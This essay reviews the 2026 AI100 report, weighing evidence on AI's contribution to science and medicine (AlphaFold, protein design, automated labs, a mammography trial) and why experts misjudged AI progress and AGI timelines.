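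The Physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. In 1982 Hopfield described a network that stores patterns as states of low energy. Given a damaged pattern, the network moves step by step to lower energy until it reaches the nearest stored pattern, as a ball rolls into the nearest valley. Hinton and his colleagues used ideas from statistical physics to build a related network that could learn from examples. The prize mainly honoured the contribution of physics to AI, although the Nobel committee also mentioned that physicists now use neural networks widely, for instance to develop new materials.

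The clearest recognition that AI was transforming a science was half of one prize, awarded for AlphaFold 2's prediction of protein structures. The work was important because the problem had been open for about 50 years. But AlphaFold 2 dates from 2020, before the period the panel covers, and prizes for past work are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research in general.

### AlphaFold and the scaling story

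AlphaFold 2 had about 93 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. DeepMind trained it on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. Assuming the cores ran at 40% of their top speed, training took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, a hundredth of GPT-3's total. Much of AlphaFold 2's advantage came from a design made for proteins. Jumper and colleagues retrained the system with individual components removed, and accuracy fell in several cases.

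AlphaFold relied heavily on measured structures that biologists had been depositing in a shared public archive since 1971, not on the sort of data a company can collect from the web. In 凤凰网科技's *四位科学家WAIC共识* (2026), Lei Bo, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, says that long-standing common standards for such data are an important reason why AlphaFold was possible. He argues that neuroscience has no equivalent because laboratories use different equipment and standards, and scientists may even draw opposite conclusions from the same dataset. His team is trying to put recordings from people, monkeys and mice into a common format before it builds larger models.

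Scaling can replace some of the specialised design. In 2022 Meta trained language models of up to 15 billion parameters to fill in missing amino acids, and the larger models contained more information about protein shapes. A system built on a 3-billion-parameter version needed no table of related proteins and was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate.

The panel's claim about scaling covers only generative AI, so AlphaFold 2, a predictive system, doesn't contradict it. But AlphaFold 2 is the best-known success of AI in science, and it owes little to scaling, the approach named in the report's title.

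### Designing proteins and materials

A better case for scaling came on 24 November, two weeks after the report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The proteins were meant to attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets, though specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

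About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News, which summarised a report by *Nature*'s news team. That rate is useful because laboratories can test far more than 20 proteins at once, and if every design has an 11% chance, testing just 20 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. Specialised systems have done better. Baker's group reported a rate of 19% in 2023 for RFdiffusion, a diffusion model for proteins, and the developers of another system, BindCraft, reported between 10% and 100% depending on the target. The targets and definitions of success differed, so these figures give only a rough ranking. OpenAI's result is surprising because its model was built for general use.

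Binding is also an early step in developing a medicine. A protein that binds to its target in a test tube may break down in the blood, provoke the immune system or bind to other molecules too.

AI has had similar success with materials. Stefano Martiniani's team trained a system on a large database of crystals to suggest new ones that might be superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. His collaborators made 18 of the suggestions they thought least likely to work, and half were superconductors, according to the Simons Foundation's *At the Simons Science Summit, Leaders Explore How AI Is Transforming Scientific Discovery* (2026). With only 18 attempts, the true rate could be from about 26% to 74%, but even 26% would be impressive for candidates that experts doubted. The success rate doesn't measure how cold the materials must be to superconduct, which largely determines how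 useful they are.

### Proposing hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents that search the literature, propose explanations and criticise one another's ideas. In 2025 researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question on which they had unpublished results. After about two days it reached much the same conclusion as they had after years of experiments, according to Zhang Jiaxin's October 2026 article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. One of the researchers, the microbiologist Tiago Costa, compared discovery to a 100-metre race in which AI lets scientists start at the 30-metre mark.

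Comparing two days with several years is misleading, because the years included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true. José Penadés, who led the work with Costa, also told *New Scientist* that all the pieces of the answer had already appeared in print, though not in one place. The system put them together, which is useful because nobody can read everything, but the result was less original than it first seemed.

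Costa's race is quite a good model of how AI saves time. Suppose a three-year project has six months of reading and planning, 24 months of experiments, and six months of analysis and writing. If AI makes everything except the experiments ten times faster, the project still takes a little over 25 months, which is 30% less. To turn years into months, AI must also make experiments faster or unnecessary. AlphaFold did that for many structures, and a good design model does it by reducing the number of failures.

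*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of more than 600 scientists with 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised models. Nearly half of the scientists used some form of AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let them finish a year's work in about ten months, which is a large gain but far short of "years to weeks". The figure also relies on people's own estimates, which were badly wrong in METR's first trial with programmers. Most of the research team works for Google.

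The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and wanted more help with checking AI's output. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes the same problem, that AI helps researchers less with lab work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found in OpenAI's data that reading and writing made up more than half of the average academic scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Those are the cheapest parts of most research projects in the natural sciences. Even so, 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

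### Running the whole investigation

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results, even though AI research should be one of the easiest subjects for agents because its experiments run on computers. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and agents have improved since. Still, writing code that runs proved to be a separate skill from producing results that specialists accept, which METR also found when its staff judged tests that models had designed.

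The best agents scored below 20% on tests that required them to reproduce whole papers, Stanford HAI reports, although repeating research should be easier than doing it for the first time. Buntz (2026), in *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, contrasts this with a chemistry test on which the best models beat human chemists on average. These scores date from April 2026 or earlier, so current models probably do better.

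Laboratory experiments also require physical work by people or machines. In July 2026 researchers asked Biomni, a system from the start-up Phylo, to plan an experiment that inserts a short stretch of DNA into a ring of DNA often used to carry genes into cells. According to Zhang, Biomni chose the sequence, worked out how to assemble the pieces and grow the bacteria, and specified a test of whether the insertion had worked. Only the bench work remained. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, warns that such plans are often less reliable than they look. He compares them to a soufflé recipe, which an inexperienced cook can follow exactly and still have the soufflé come out flat.

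Engineers are bringing AI into laboratory work in two ways. LabOS, from teams at Stanford and Princeton, gives a person at the bench smart glasses through which AI watches the work and warns when something departs from the plan. A system by Wanli Ouyang's team in Shenzhen operates the instruments itself, reading their screens and clicking their buttons while a robot arm moves the samples. On some tasks that involved adjusting an X-ray scanner, the share it completed without help rose from about 33% to over 80%, 凤凰网科技 reports. Other laboratories already use robots to run experiments around the clock, on subjects from batteries to cancer therapies. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that these robots still need people to fix them.

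Whether AI-powered laboratories become normal within a decade depends on what "AI-powered" means. If it means that staff use AI every day, many laboratories already qualify. If it means that robots make routine, repeated measurements and choose the next sample, ten years seems realistic for chemistry and materials science. Fieldwork, animal studies and clinical trials will take much longer, because better software does not make cells divide or patients recover faster.

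### A trial in breast cancer screening

Randomized trials are a well-established way to find out whether a new medical tool helps. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of one such trial, of about 106,000 Swedish women, in *The Lancet*. In one group, two radiologists examined each woman's mammogram, which is the normal practice. In the other, AI first rated the risk of cancer. Most images then went to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, with suspicious areas marked. Like AlphaFold, this AI estimates a quantity and is not a chatbot.

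Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. An interim analysis had found that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which tend to be more dangerous, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The numbers of cancers behind these percentages are informative:

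| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The two groups were almost equal in size, so chance should have given them about the same number of cancers. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up before the next screening. The next screening would probably have caught some of the others, which AI helped find a year or two earlier. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The trial can't yet distinguish between these possibilities, and it was too small and short to show whether AI saves lives.

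The trial's main purpose was to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, so the doubt about the 12% matters less than it may seem. A safe way to save nearly half of the reading work would be valuable on its own. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer later cancers to 18% more, and the researchers had set the limit in advance at 20% more. The result applies to one AI product, used by experienced radiologists in one country.

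Few medical uses of AI have evidence this good. Buntz quotes the AI Index's conclusion that "rigorous evidence remains limited". In 2024, Suhana Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 studies of language models in health care and found that only 5% used data from real patient care. Many of the others tested models on exam questions, which measure medical knowledge but not whether patients do better when a doctor uses the model.

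### How to check what machines find

The panel asks how scientists should validate machine-generated findings, and having more hypotheses makes this problem worse. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and a laboratory tests them all with an experiment that detects 80% of true effects and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. The laboratory will confirm 40 true hypotheses and about 48 false ones, so more than half of its confirmed findings will be wrong. If 200 of the hypotheses are true, the same experiment will confirm 160 true ones and 40 false ones, so 80% of the confirmed findings will be correct. AI therefore helps much more by proposing better hypotheses than by proposing more of them.

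Automated checks can introduce errors. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Software had identified the products from X-ray measurements. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reviewed the data by hand and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, largely because the software had mistaken known compounds for new ones.

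*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains why AI-driven discovery will be harder in biology than in mathematics. Biological tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of an answer. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but Zitnik considers the evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, still largely anecdotal. She proposes that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, which would at least let others trace mistakes.

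The panel also asks how involved people should stay. In one of Zhang's examples, a Stanford geneticist gave an AI system called Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region, and it missed a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells until she corrected it. She could correct it because she knew the data, so a laboratory that stops training people to do such analysis may lose the ability to supervise AI. When a wrong answer leads only to a failed test, a second opinion on every step would waste most of the benefit, but drug trials need more supervision because they put patients at risk.

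### What neural networks have explained about the mind

The panel also concludes that neural networks have explained little about human intelligence, even though the brain inspired them and Hopfield's network was partly a model of memory. A system can reproduce a result without working in the same way. AlphaFold 2, a simpler case, predicts the final shape of a protein very well, but biologists have not learned from it how the chain folds.

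Some evidence supports the other side. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2021 that activity inside language models could predict much of the brain activity of people reading or listening to the same sentences. Models that were better at guessing the next word also predicted brain activity better. This suggests that prediction plays a part in how people understand language. It doesn't show that the brain uses anything like a transformer, since two systems that process the same sentences will respond to many of the same features.

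The way people learn strongly supports the panel's view. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. Larger training sets are unlikely to reveal how a child learns from so few words.

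## Why experts did not foresee the progress

The previous AI100 panel, led by Littman, foresaw few of these advances, although it knew the technology well and published its report only 14 months before ChatGPT came out. In *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the panel wrote that language models could already produce stories, poems and computer code that often passed for human work. The chapter on language processing credits growing data and computing power with supporting this leap. The panel also printed DALL·E's pictures of a stained-glass window with a blue strawberry, and pointed out that the system was combining visual features in new ways.

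The panel didn't say where all this might lead within five years. In the interview that hpd published, Rahwan describes the 2021 report as very positive about the potential for rapid progress, but says that it missed the "ChatGPT moment". Brown University's announcement of the report gave examples of AI in daily life, such as choosing a film and helping with medical diagnoses, but didn't mention talking to a computer about any subject.

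Four of the 2021 panel's statements are specific enough to compare with events, or nearly so:

| Statement in 2021 | What happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The dominance of deep learning may be ending | Large neural networks took over more of the field | Wrong |
| People may use AI for deliberate deception | Convincing fake images, voices and video are cheap and common | Right |
| The field is still far from fully general AI | Models prove famous conjectures but can't do every job | Right so far, under strict definitions |
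| Models lack deep understanding, which limits their use in many sensitive applications | People ask chatbots about illness and legal trouble, and the answers still contain errors | Too vague to judge |

The 2021 panel misjudged the direction of deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, usually on a lot of data. It thought that limits on computing power, model size and data were starting to drive researchers back to components that experts design for particular tasks. The 2026 panel names two of the same limits in its first takeaway. It may be right, because the next step up in scale now costs billions of dollars, up from millions in 2021. It also expects reasoning, not hand-designed components, to take over. But the 2021 panel gave a similar warning just before scaling produced its largest gains so far.

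The first panel made the opposite mistake in 2016, when it expected autonomous transport to be commonplace soon. Ten years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in a number of American and Chinese cities, but most people have never ridden in one. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes the panel's report as covering eight areas in which AI was beginning to affect city life. They included transport, home robots, health care and education, but not software development or mathematics. Hinton made a similar mistake to the panel's in 2016 when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. A rare failure in driving or diagnosis can kill someone, so a system that usually works is not good enough for either task.

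### A forecast with numbers

The AI100 panels rarely attached numbers to their expectations. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several tests. One was MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The median forecast for the end of June 2022 was 12.7%. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the actual result was 50.3%, a level the forecasters had expected in about 2025.

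The forecasters also underestimated progress on the MMLU exam questions, predicting a score of 57% when the result was about 67%. But progress was a little slower than they had predicted on a test with images altered to fool the model.

Extrapolating from the trend on MATH would have made the forecasts much more pessimistic. The researchers who created the test had compared models of different sizes and calculated that, if the pattern continued, a score of 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 has. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% with 540 billion parameters.

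Minerva was a version of PaLM, and Google's results show where its score came from:

| System | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| Minerva, which is PaLM with further training on mathematical text | 33.6% |
| Minerva, taking the most common answer from many attempts | 50.3% |

PaLM has three times as many parameters as GPT-3, yet it scored below the forecast of 12.7%. So the forecasters were nearly right about what a larger general model could do on its own. They did not foresee the effect of better-chosen data and repeated attempts. Size still mattered, since a version with 8 billion parameters reached only 14.1% after the same further training.

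### Why insiders underestimated scaling

According to Stanford HAI, Wooldridge ended his Stanford talk by asking why AI insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. In the hpd interview, Rahwan attributes this to the surprising power of scaling laws. He says AI researchers used to think smarter machines would need new scientific ideas, but progress was faster than expected because it only took larger versions of existing systems.

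Part of the error came from believing that the next advance depended on an unknown discovery. A forecaster who believes this can't estimate when the advance will come, and tends to assume it is far off. Some leading researchers had spent years training networks to predict video, hoping the networks would learn how the world works, and were surprised at how much a network could learn from just predicting text.

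Minerva fits Rahwan's account less well because it used further training and voting, which were hardly conceptual breakthroughs but were more than scaling. Scaling laws also don't explain the failure he mentions first, since the 2021 panel could not have used a formula for loss to predict how many people would want to use a free chatbot.

Distrust of extrapolated trends probably contributed too. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling laws in 2020, so the 2021 panel could have extrapolated from them. But researchers had good reasons not to, since AI had been through several booms that ended in disappointment, and most exponential trends stop sooner or later. The distrust has persisted despite the progress. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general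 AI. They may yet be right, since the question was about general AI rather than the next model.

Even someone who trusted the scaling laws would have had trouble using them to predict abilities. If a problem takes ten steps and a single mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 95%, 60%. A steady improvement in accuracy on each step looks like a sudden leap in the score. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that many apparent leaps in language models' abilities came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that measures which give partial credit often show smooth progress.

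Their argument helps explain the surprises, but they would still have been hard to avoid. A forecaster would have had to know in advance which partial measure to track and how high it had to go before the model became useful.

Growth in spending also made the progress hard to foresee. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 1,600 times as much compute as training GPT-3 in 2020. If chips delivered 40% more computation per dollar each year, a constant budget would have bought only about five times as much compute by 2025. Larger budgets must account for the remaining factor of about 300. By the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, a fivefold increase in compute lowers the loss by 8%, while a 1,600-fold increase lowers it by 31%. A forecaster in 2020 could have been right about both chips and scaling laws and still have expected far too little progress by assuming that no company would spend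 so much.

Unexpected investment helps explain the progress since ChatGPT set off the investment boom, but it can't explain the MATH result, which came five months earlier. The boom was partly a response to previous progress, and this sort of feedback is hard to forecast because each surprising advance attracts investment that helps produce the next.

### Whether forecasts are still too low

Experts have continued to underestimate AI, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. So did Todd, who had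 argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030.

Leaders of AI companies proved slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That error is small for a short forecast, but a five-year forecast that was off by the same factor of up to three could be ten years too early. Company leaders also see unreleased models and help to decide what their companies build, so their record is weak evidence of how well anyone else could have done. Any period of unusually fast progress will also make optimists look like good forecasters.

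Extrapolation can also overshoot. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares projected task lengths with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He converts models' general benchmark scores to time horizons on METR's scale. At an 80% success rate, these horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, were more than 110 times as long.

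A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's 50% horizon has recently done, real work would be about a year and a half behind the benchmarks. That lag alone would not suggest that AI is stalling. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, so the lag is growing. Part of the gap exists because the companies' tasks are messier than METR's.

Naam's evidence doesn't contradict Todd's, because the two writers criticise different forecasters. Most forecasters expected too little progress, but a smaller group applied the steepest benchmark trend to all work and, on Naam's figures, expected too much.

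### Defining and dating general AI

The longest-running forecast in the field concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine as capable as a person in all areas. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Because this definition is about work, meeting it depends on reliability and perhaps on robots. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead proposed a scale that rates systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform and the range of tasks on which they do so. They put ChatGPT at the lowest level, "emerging" AGI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared models with a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on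 storing new long-term memories.

Other researchers care most about how efficiently a system learns. By that standard, a model that proves a famous conjecture after reading trillions of words may be less general than a child who picks up a new game in ten minutes. Two people who agree on every test result can therefore disagree about whether the same model is an early AGI, half an AGI or no AGI.

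Small differences in wording also change the dates researchers give. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the forecast from a survey one year before.

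In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and avoided the term AGI. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming that this happens before the end of the century. These medians therefore leave out the possibility that it takes longer or never happens.

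The word "every" partly explains why the dates are more than 20 years away, even though AI is already proving theorems that generations of mathematicians could not. Suppose there are 300 such occupations, and in some future year AI has a 99% chance of outperforming the best professionals in each. If the chances are independent, AI has only about a 5% chance of doing so in all 300. Real occupations are related, so the true effect is smaller, but a single occupation in which AI lags can still delay the date by decades. AI could transform most office work long before then.

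The institute also collected these answers in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics. Todd's finding that superforecasters have been too cautious is only a weak reason to suspect that the dates are too late, because an error over 18 months may not carry over to a question about the middle of the century.

### What the panel's outlook commits it to

The 2026 panel's claim that scaling is running into limits could prove wrong, as its predecessor's similar warning did, but its general outlook is very hard to prove wrong. In takeaway 12, as Smith reproduces it, the panel expects the next five years to surprise us as much as the last five if the current pace continues. The prediction no longer applies if the pace drops, and even if the pace continues, testing it requires a way to measure surprise and a decision about who counts as "us". By contrast, everybody could see that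 Steinhardt's forecasters had missed by 38 percentage points.

Expecting to be surprised is also an odd position for a forecaster. Someone who predicts a score of 60% on a future test but expects the result to be surprisingly high should predict a higher score. A forecaster can reasonably expect a surprise without knowing its direction, but should then give a wider range, perhaps from 30% to 95%. If the takeaway means this second kind of surprise, it is sound advice to prepare for several futures, including a disappointing one.

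The condition is also vague, because "pace" could mean several things. If it means the time horizon of agents, which has been growing about tenfold a year, five more years would take it from a working week to roughly 2,000 years of one person's work. If it means training compute, growth of fivefold a year would require over 3,000 times as much by 2031, more than the world's chip factories are on course to supply. If it means the number of users, growth has to slow because there aren't enough people. The panel can't have meant all of these, and each implies a different forecast for 2031.

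The panel warned that its report would soon be out of date, and this was true for capabilities. At METR's latest rate, agents' time horizon grew about sixfold between the panel's writing workshop in early 2026 and publication. The warning applies much less to who owns the leading models, how organisations adopt them or what the 2024 Nobel Prizes recognised, because none of these changes in a few months.

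A few probabilities with deadlines would have made the report's forecasts easier for the 2031 panel to evaluate. Suppose the 2026 panel had given a 70% chance that agents would produce most new medical hypotheses that reach a clinical trial by 2031. A common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast would score 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't, with lower scores being better. One score would prove little, but several dozen would show whether AI100's experts are getting better at forecasting.
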